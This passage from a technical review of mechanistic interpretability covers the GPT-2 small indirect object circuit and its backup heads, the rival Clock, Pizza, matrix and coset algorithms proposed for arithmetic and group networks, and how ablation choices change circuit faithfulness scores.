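- **Minimality:** for every head *v* in the circuit there should be some set *K* of other heads in it for which |*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)| is large. Each head should make a difference in at least one setting. (The main text of *Interpretability in the Wild* misprints this formula, but a figure caption has it right.)

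The circuit kept 3.10 of the original 3.56, or 87%, which leaves a faithfulness gap of 0.46. The percentage depends on how the rest of the model is ablated.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads did better on this test. Wang and colleagues left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the fuzzy heads, and the gap fell to about 0.1, probably in part because there were no negative heads to lower the right name's score. But the simpler circuit did worse on completeness. When the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, the full model performed much better than the 13-head circuit, while the 26-head circuit stayed close to the full model.

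The 26-head circuit failed a harder version of the completeness test. Instead of choosing *K* at random, Wang and colleagues built *K* head by head to make the gap as large as possible, and reached gaps of up to 3.09. The sets mixed heads from several classes, so it was hard to tell from them what the circuit was missing. On this test the 26-head circuit did no better than the simple one.

Every head passed the minimality test, some only narrowly. Removing the weakest backup heads changed the logit difference by 0.04, about 1% of the original. The criterion is lenient because it examines one head at a time. Niels and Iván, two participants in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, give the example of two nodes that always output +1 and −1. Removing either one ruins the result, so both count as necessary, but removing both changes nothing. They also point out that faithfulness is the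 special case of completeness where *K* is empty, so a circuit that fails on faithfulness cannot pass on completeness.

The circuit also led to a prediction about new inputs. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something to Mary, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this attack without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" in these prompts, which their account does not cover.

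### Backup heads

To check for further name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the model without these heads, they found other heads now writing the right name, and selected eight of them as backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mostly to John. The negative name movers also changed after the removal, and one began to support the right answer.

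A small effect from ablating a component doesn't show that the component matters little. The name movers write most of the answer in the intact model, but removing them barely affects the result because backup heads make up for the loss. Removing only a backup head also changes little, because the name movers are still there.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference on their own prompts by 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. They also prove that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

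To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a backup head above a non-backup head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But the researcher has to know the primary heads first. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking no longer found the backups.

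Compensation of this kind is common. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in models of several families and sizes on ordinary training text. It is usually incomplete, but it varies widely between prompts and sometimes overshoots the original effect, so multiplying an ablation result by a fixed factor can't correct for it. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, but Rushing and Nanda still consider the cause unexplained.

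Researchers also disagree about whether backups switch on. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensating heads are active all along. To test this, they weaken a signal gradually instead of deleting it. A head that switches on should contribute nothing new until the signal falls below some level, whereas the contribution of a head that always responds in proportion should change linearly with the signal. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads the intervention could reach responded linearly. All seven opposed the signal, so weakening it also weakened their opposition.

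This plausibly explains the negative name movers, which have less to suppress when no other head is promoting the right name, but it may not explain every case of backup. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that the backup heads, unlike the negative ones, have no large negative effect in the intact model and compensate by a different mechanism. Either way, ablating a single head measures its contribution minus whatever the rest of the model compensates for.

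The completeness criterion requires a circuit to contain all the backups, and Niels and Iván think one can argue for or against that. Including them makes sense if the goal is to predict what happens when someone damages or edits the model, but they are less relevant to explaining how the undamaged model arrives at "Mary".

### MLPs and errors

All 26 components of the circuit are attention heads. Wang and colleagues focused on heads because only heads move information between positions, and they left all 12 MLP layers running in every test of the circuit. The 87% is therefore the performance of the 26 heads and all the MLPs together.

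The few experiments on MLPs show mainly that these layers can't be ignored. Removing the first one reversed the preference, so that the model favoured John. Removing any later one on its own had little effect, but removing all the later ones together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. As with the backup heads, testing components one at a time missed their joint effect. Path patching doesn't help either, since it counts a route through an MLP as direct. What the MLPs compute for this task remains largely unknown.

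The circuit also explains the model's successes much better than its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that the circuit gave the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. On the other errors, the circuit gave the right answer. Because errors make up less than 1% of prompts, they hardly affect an average logit difference. The model's logits for the two names tend to be close when it makes a mistake, so a small distortion could flip the result. But a gap in agreement remained when Zhang and colleagues compared prompts on which the logits were equally close.

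They then restored omitted heads at 63 head-position combinations. On new prompts, the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the other prompts fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of similar structure reached at most 41.3%. The heads that Wang and colleagues left out therefore had a specific effect that the faithfulness score had not shown.

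### The same steps with different heads

A circuit found in one fully trained model might be an accident of that model's training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examined this possibility in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using copies saved over 300 billion tokens of training. Individual heads changed function during training. In the smallest of these models, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over this function, and the model's performance remained steady.

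To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues used path patching to calculate a share for each of its steps:

share = effect of the heads with the expected role / effect of all heads on the same receiver

For the step from S-inhibition heads to name movers, for example, the share's denominator includes every earlier head that affects the name movers. If unfamiliar heads had taken over a step, its share would have dropped. The shares stayed fairly level throughout training, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, which produces the answer.

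This is good evidence that information keeps flowing through the same kinds of heads, but the tests for each role were lenient. A head could count as a name mover with a copy score just over 10%, and as an induction or duplicate-token head with an above-average score. The circuits also differed in detail. The 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. Heads that suppress repeated names helped the Pythia models by lowering the wrong name's logit, whereas the negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the right name's logit. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

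The number of heads that carry the answer can vary between training runs. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten Pythia models of 160 million parameters that differ only in their random starting point, and looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer in each. A set counts as carrying the answer if replacing its outputs with those from another prompt makes the model prefer the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. All ten models were 91% to 99% accurate, but two needed one head, four needed two, three needed three, and the smallest set found in the last model had five.

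The number of heads needed to carry the answer also changed within a single run. In one model, the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from 93% to 29%, while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%. These counts somewhat exaggerate small changes, because a set of heads that slips from 91% to 89% no longer qualifies. They also measure only the number of heads, not what each head does, so they don't contradict Tigges and colleagues. The sequence of steps may hold more widely than a list of heads such as 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which describes one training run.

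Evidence from other models is less detailed. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium and found that some of the heads that directly affect the output do not attend to either name. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) covers three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. In each model, the study isolated part of the internal representation at the repeated name and at the final token, and intervening on that part reversed the model's choice of name. All six models therefore hold the information that determines the choice of name at the two positions where the GPT-2 small circuit would place it, although they could compute it in different ways.

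## Modular addition and group operations: rival algorithms

Researchers can run a small network trained on arithmetic on every possible input, whereas evidence for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small can only come from a sample of sentences. They can also write each candidate algorithm for the arithmetic network as an exact formula. Several teams have done both and still disagreed about which algorithm the network runs.

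### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Hours on a clock add modulo 12 in the same way, so 10 + 3 makes 1. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right, but it did badly on the rest until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

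According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained model places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles:

1. The embedding turns each number *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie on the circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these values into the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*). For example, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
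3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest for the right answer.
4. The model does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

The last step matters because one frequency separates the answers poorly. With a modulus of 7 and a frequency of 1, the scores for 3 + 5 are cos(2π(8 − *c*)/7). The right answer, 1, scores 1 because 8 − 1 is a full turn of the circle, but 2 still scores about 0.62. A second frequency widens the gap:

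| Candidate answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The right answer's lead over the closest wrong answer grows from 0.38 to 1.60. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about the full-sized model, where neighbours of the right answer also score high on any single circle. With 113 numbers, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998.

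Nanda and colleagues found that their model relied on five frequencies. A weighted sum of five cosines, one per frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits, and using this sum in place of the real logits reduced the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while deleting any other frequency did not increase it. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, a simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

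These results are strong evidence that the model uses circles. Later disputes are mostly about the second step, in which the network combines two separate numbers into their sum.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues then used their hypothesis to construct two new measures, which they calculated throughout training:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in *a* + *b* at the five key frequencies. It is low if the circular algorithm can solve the task by itself.
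- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. It is low if the model has memorised the answers, because memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies and so survive the loss of a few.

The token-loss difference for induction heads was a proxy for a behaviour. Restricted and excluded loss are proxies for a mechanism, and they are informative only if the hypothesis about that mechanism is at least roughly right. They showed three phases:

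| Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: memorisation | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400: circuit formation | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000: cleanup | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the second phase, training and test loss barely moved. But excluded loss rose, which shows that the model was coming to depend on the key frequencies even for pairs it had already memorised. The circular algorithm was therefore developing for thousands of epochs before test accuracy rose. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, because the circular algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, their models did not grok.

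The two measures helped explain the jump but could not have predicted it. Nanda and colleagues needed the fully trained model to identify which five frequencies to keep or delete, and they had no general rule for when test accuracy would start to rise.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found a second algorithm. They named the first algorithm the Clock and the second the Pizza. Both place the two numbers on a circle, but the Clock then adds their angles, whereas the Pizza takes the midpoint between their positions.

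A clock face shows why a midpoint is enough. If two hours add up to 8, their midpoint lies on the line that joins 4 and 10, the two hours that give 8 when doubled. The midpoint of 4 and 4 is at 4, on the rim. The midpoint of 3 and 5 is a little further in, and that of 2 and 6 is halfway to the centre. The midpoint of 0 and 8 is on the other side of the centre, towards 10. Every sum has its own line, so the network only has to work out which pair of opposite "pizza slices" contains the midpoint.

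The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The hours 1 and 7 also add up to 8, but their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is odd, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

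The two algorithms give an answer *c* these scores at each frequency:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm's score depend on the distance between the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues used this difference and one other to define measures that can classify a network automatically.

**Gradient symmetricity** compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two input embeddings:

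gradient symmetricity = average of sim(∂*Q*/∂*E*ₐ, ∂*Q*/∂*E*_b)

Here *Q* is the logit for some answer, *E*ₐ and *E*_b are the embeddings of the two numbers, and sim is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average is over 100 random combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the same change to either one has the same effect and the measure is close to 1. The Clock multiplies parts of one embedding by parts of the other, so the effects generally differ.

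**Distance irrelevance** measures whether the logit of the right answer depends on the distance between the inputs:

distance irrelevance = (average spread among pairs with the same *b* − *a*) / (spread among all pairs)

"Spread" is the standard deviation of the right answer's logit. If the distance completely determines this logit, all pairs with the same distance have the same logit, and the measure is 0. The measure is close to 1 if the distance makes no difference.

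| | Network with constant attention | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Zhong and colleagues' classification | Pizza | Clock |

Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of a network's attention could depend on the input. As they increased this share, trained networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, with wider networks switching at a higher share. They suggest this happens because attention can multiply two inputs, as the Clock requires, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which the MLP can easily compute. Networks on both sides of the switch were 100% accurate, so measuring accuracy would not have detected the change in algorithm.

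A formula that fits the logits well may still describe the wrong algorithm. After isolating one circle in the constant-attention network, Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%. Someone who had tested only the Clock might have been satisfied with that result. Restricted loss could not distinguish the two algorithms either. It keeps only the waves in *a* + *b*, which averages the Pizza's extra factor over all distances. This leaves about 0.64 times the Clock's score, so the same answer still scores highest.

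The two algorithms may also cover only a minority of networks. Among one-layer transformers, 34% met Zhong and colleagues' strict cutoff for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of transformers with two to four layers. The other networks had embeddings arranged in lines or more complicated curves, and the team left most of the analysis of these to future work.

### Two algorithms or one

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the networks learn different algorithms. They downloaded the two example networks and studied all neurons of the same frequency together, using their values before the non-linear function. In a Clock, pairs with the same sum should share a point on the rim of a circle, but the values in the supposed Clock network formed a filled disc, as they did in the Pizza network. Two dimensions accounted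 for more than 99% of the variance in both networks. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs again gave nearly the same results. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training.

This is strong evidence that the early parts of the networks are alike. But the same two networks still differ greatly in how much their outputs depend on the distance between the inputs, as Zhong and colleagues measured. The new comparison also found small but statistically significant differences between the two designs.

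Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general description that covers both. It draws on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to provide exact remainders like these. Instead, each neuron responds to numbers that lie close together on its circle, and neurons with different frequencies jointly narrow down the answer.

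McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that implement breadth-first search with different data structures. On this view, both earlier teams described implementation details of the same algorithm. The general description fits many designs and depths and correctly predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus. But it is less informative about any particular network. For example, unlike the Pizza description, it does not predict that a damaged network will fail on nearly opposite numbers. Causal scrubbing involves a similar trade-off between vague and specific hypotheses.

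### Matrices or cosets

Addition modulo 113 is a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo a prime is another. It has the same structure as addition because multiplying two powers of a number adds their exponents. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the analysis of addition to multiplication.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, looked for an algorithm that would work for any group. Their main example was *S*₅, the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects. A network with one hidden layer takes two reorderings and has to output the single reordering that has the same effect as carrying out both.

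Their algorithm comes from representation theory, which studies how matrices can represent the members of a group. The network stores a matrix for each reordering and multiplies the two input matrices, which gives the matrix of the combined reordering. It then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate answer and sums the diagonal entries to get the trace. In the simplest version, the trace counts the objects that end up where they started. If the candidate is right, undoing it returns all five objects to their places, so the trace is 5. A wrong candidate gives a trace of at most 3, because at least two objects must be out of place if any are.

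For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), twice the Clock's score. Chughtai and colleagues therefore regard the Clock as a special case. In their main *S*₅ network, traces from two kinds of matrix explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Deleting the part of the hidden layer that corresponded to the product of the larger matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. They also calculated restricted and excluded loss for this network and found the same three phases as in modular addition.

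*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same network design and task but concluded instead that the neurons sort reorderings into sets called cosets. One such set contains every reordering that moves object 1 to position 5.

The simplest case uses two sets. A reordering is even or odd depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps, and combining one of each kind gives an odd result. Suppose that a neuron receives +1 from an even first input and −1 from an odd one, with the signs reversed for the second input:

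| First input | Second input | Sum | Combined reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −1 − 1 = −2 | Odd |

A sum of zero means that the result is even. The neuron's non-linear function, ReLU, turns negative values into zero, so the neuron misses negative sums and the network needs a second neuron with opposite signs. Other neurons similarly detect whether the result moves a particular object to a particular position. Together, the 25 combinations of object and position identify the reordering.

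Much of the evidence cannot distinguish the two accounts. With cosets of this kind, a candidate's score is the number of objects it sends to the same position as the true result does. The same number of objects return to their original places when the true result is applied and the candidate is then undone, and this number is the trace. Both algorithms therefore predict the same logits, so the close match that Chughtai and colleagues found supports both equally.

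Stander and colleagues looked for evidence on which the accounts differ. They devised an algorithm score for single neurons:

coset concentration = (sum of a neuron's variances within each coset) / (its variance over all reorderings)

A neuron scores 0 if its value is constant on each coset. In 228 networks trained on *S*₅ or the corresponding group for six objects, the vast majority of neurons scored below 0.000001 for some choice of cosets. The matrix account does not predict this. Stander and colleagues also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that one neuron could detect both odd cases in the table. The *S*₅ networks remained fully accurate and their loss fell sharply. Apart from the even–odd case, they found no sign that the networks multiply matrices.

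### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tested the explanations in another way. If researchers understand a network, they argue, they should be able to prove something about its accuracy with less work than it takes to try every input. They wrote programs that use an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy:

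1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate a lower limit on how far the idealised network's logit for the right answer exceeds every other logit.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's logits could deviate from the idealised ones.
4. Count an input as proved correct if the lead in step 2 is larger than the deviation in step 3.

For example, if the right answer leads by at least 5 and the deviation can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must give the right answer. A false explanation cannot make the guarantee too high, because it only increases the deviation or reduces the lead.

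Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on *S*₅. The coset explanation gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0% for all of them, although their actual accuracy averaged 100%. The matrix explanation gave no useful guarantee either, because it does not specify how the neurons multiply the matrices.

They then proposed a third explanation that combines features of both. Each reordering of four objects corresponds to a way of moving the corners of a tetrahedron onto one another. For *S*₅, the equivalent shape is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron handles one pair of these points, and the network needs neurons for every pair. Because the idealised network treats all inputs symmetrically, a program can check its accuracy with a single run.

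This explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. For most of the other networks, the guarantee was 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected these networks and found that many departed from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of points.

The new explanation also accounts for a puzzling earlier result from Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the common kind needs at least 25 neurons and the rare kind at least 100.

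A guarantee of 0% does not prove an explanation false. The explanation may be incomplete, or the researchers may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when translating it into a program. Wu and colleagues confirmed the main observations of both earlier teams in all the networks they examined. They consider both accounts correct about individual neurons but incomplete about how the neurons work together.

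Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. This casts doubt on how much the original interventions had shown. An unexpected result can count strongly against an explanation, but an expected result supports it only if rival explanations predict something else.

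### Identifiability

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the evidence would allow only one value for it, given enough data. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examine whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability identify a single explanation in this sense. They distinguish two research strategies:

- **Where-then-what:** researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then interpret its parts. The study of indirect object identification largely followed this order.
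- **What-then-where:** researchers first choose a candidate algorithm, then search the network for activations that correspond to its steps. They use activation patching to check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Eberle and colleagues' proposal to begin with known algorithms fits this strategy.

Méloux and colleagues applied both strategies to networks small enough that they could try every candidate. One network computed XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. With the first strategy, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, giving about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation. The second strategy found 159 perfect matches between an algorithm and parts of the network, and more than one algorithm could match, so it did not lead to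 a unique explanation either.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so reproducing its behaviour is a much easier test than reproducing addition modulo 113. The number of valid explanations grew with network size.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation may not need to be unique. If several explanations correctly predict a network's behaviour and allow people to change it as intended, each may be good enough. Researchers who want a single explanation would need stricter criteria, or could require an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

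The pragmatic reply is convincing when the explanations agree on everything relevant to the purpose. The matrix and coset accounts predict the same scores for an intact *S*₅ network, so either is enough for someone who only wants to predict its answers. But only the coset account gives a reason to expect that replacing ReLU with the absolute value would help. The choice between the Clock and the Pizza also matters to anyone who wants to know which sums a damaged network will get wrong. The alternative circuits compared in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not functionally interchangeable either. Anyone who accepts several explanations on pragmatic grounds therefore has to specify which predictions and interventions the explanations should agree on.

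## Published circuits measured again

Wang and colleagues measured 87% faithfulness for the indirect object circuit using one method of ablating the rest of GPT-2 small. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit with other reasonable ablations. The scores changed considerably, and one version gave a median well over 100%.

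### Six choices behind a score

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation experiment by six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Whole layers, heads and MLPs, single neurons, or learned features |
| Component type | A node's entire output, a single edge, or a path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, the value from another prompt, or random noise |
| Token positions | All positions alike, or only those the circuit names |
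| Direction | Corrupted values into a clean run, or clean values into a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

Whether a patching result counts as success depends on both the direction of the patch and the set of components patched. To check whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, a researcher can corrupt everything outside the circuit in a clean run, or restore only the circuit in a corrupted run. Restoring is more lenient, because the clean activations also reach later components outside the circuit, which can then help produce the answer.

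Seven earlier studies used seven different combinations:

| Subject of the study | Parts | Component type | Replacement value | Positions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Nodes | Clean prompt | All | Restore the circuit |
| Factual recall | Layers | Nodes | Clean prompt | Specific | Restore the circuit |
| Indirect objects | Heads | Nodes | Average | Specific | Ablate the rest |
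| Automated search (ACDC) | Heads, MLPs | Edges | Corrupted prompt | All | Ablate the rest |
| Docstrings | Heads | Nodes | Clean prompt | All | Restore the circuit |
| Later years ("greater than") | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted prompt | All | Ablate the rest |
| Sports players | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted prompt | Specific | Ablate the rest |

A faithfulness of 80% in one row therefore doesn't mean the same as 80% in another.

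### The indirect object circuit above 100%

For the indirect object circuit, Miller and colleagues varied the ablation, the prompts and the arithmetic:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Treat all token positions alike | Lower |
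| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Test only prompts that name the subject first | Higher than for prompts that name the indirect object first |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Substantially higher |

The change from heads to edges matters most, because Wang and colleagues specified the connections between heads as well as the heads. Edge ablation at the named positions is the closest match to their claim, and this version has a median score well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favors the right name by more than the full model does. Under their faithfulness criterion, exceeding the full model's score is as much a failure as falling short of it.

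An invented example shows how a stricter ablation can raise the score. Head P raises the correct name's logit by 3. Head N, in a later layer, reads what P wrote and lowers the same logit by 1. Other heads add 0.3, so the full model's logit difference is 2.3. The published circuit includes the connections from P and N to the output, but not the one from P to N.

- **Ablating nodes** replaces only the other heads. P and N keep every connection between them, so the result is 3 − 1 = 2, or 87% of the full model's.
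- **Ablating edges** also cuts the unlisted connection. N receives only P's average output and no longer lowers the logit, so the result is 3, or 130%.

Miller and colleagues did not trace the overshoot to particular connections. The real circuit contains two heads that lower the correct name's logit, so a missing connection of this kind is a plausible cause.

The order of averaging also matters, because a prompt on which the model barely prefers one name over the other can dominate an average of per-prompt percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues' method divides the circuit's average by the model's, which gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

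### Scores on single prompts

Miller and colleagues found that the indirect object circuit matches the model on average but differs from it on many individual prompts. The middle half of the faithfulness scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average, because very high and very low scores can cancel out and make a circuit look faithful.

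Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider most of this variation harmless. They studied unfaithfulness, which is the distance of a circuit's score from the ideal value of 1:

unfaithfulness = |1 − *Q*(circuit) / *Q*(model)|

Here *Q* is how much the output metric changes when the clean prompt replaces the corrupted one. If the model hardly responds to the change, *Q*(model) is close to zero and even a small error produces an enormous ratio. On one prompt that required a plural verb, a circuit of 31 edges was off by about 27%, while a larger circuit was off by about 8,000%. Wu and colleagues found that extreme values usually came from prompts with a small *Q*(model), where the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller. The pattern held even when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so the main cause cannot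 be that an average circuit fits unusual prompts poorly.

This explains the extreme outliers well, but it doesn't rule out that the indirect object circuit fails on particular prompts. Wu and colleagues tested circuits from their own search method, not the one Wang and colleagues found by hand. Zhang and colleagues' results on the model's errors also suggest failures that close logits alone do not explain.

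### Docstrings and sports players

The docstring circuit comes from a four-layer attention-only model. Given a Python function and the beginning of its documentation, the model has to name the parameter that the documentation describes next. The original researchers specified the circuit's edges and token positions but evaluated only whole heads, at all positions. They measured how often the correct parameter had the highest logit.

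When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit did significantly better with average values than with values from another prompt. The original researchers might therefore have trusted their circuit more or less if they had used different values. The circuit scored low when restricted to its named positions, which suggests that it also relies on computation at other positions. Distinguishing positions had raised the indirect object circuit's score, so the same change in method can move two circuits' scores in opposite directions.

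The sports-player circuit, from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, shows most clearly how the replacement value affects the result. The model reads a line such as "Phil Simms plays the sport of" and has to choose between football, baseball and basketball. Ablating the entire model gives two different baselines:

- With average values, about 33% of answers are right. The averages don't identify the player, so the model can only guess.
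- With values from another prompt, 0% are right. The other prompt always names a player of a different sport, so the model gives that player's sport.

The circuit also scored 0% when the replacement values came from another prompt, but did far better when they were averages. Values from another prompt add evidence for a wrong answer, which the circuit has to outweigh. The effect was milder for indirect objects, where the replacement prompts contain three unrelated names and favour neither candidate. Miller and colleagues add that the 0% score does not refute the original study, which aimed to locate where the model recalls facts and did not claim to find the full circuit.

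### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit depends on the ablation as well as the prompts, because the ablation partly determines the task. Their clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a program called Tracr compiled it from code. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". For "y x z x w", the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4.

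One edge in this model carries only information about token positions. Because the third position is the same in every prompt, replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt changes nothing and makes the edge appear unnecessary, while replacing it with zero destroys the information and makes the edge appear essential. Conmy and colleagues counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, but tested search programs that used values from other prompts. They therefore penalized the programs for leaving out an edge whose importance this kind of ablation cannot reveal. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the correct circuit and to run the programs, and made all three programs work on edges, each program recovered the circuit perfectly.

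The same reasoning applies to the indirect object identification task. Mean ablation over prompts from the same template preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit must also include the components that make the model expect a name.

The argument is convincing for replacement values, since each type preserves different information, but it is weaker for the other choices. Miller and colleagues say that researchers who specify edges or positions should test those, which makes these choices part of the hypothesis rather than the task. The number of prompts used to compute an average is a measurement choice, and changing it does not pose a new question about GPT-2. Zero ablation is also an imperfect way to define a broader task because it can disrupt much else.

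### Three strict tests

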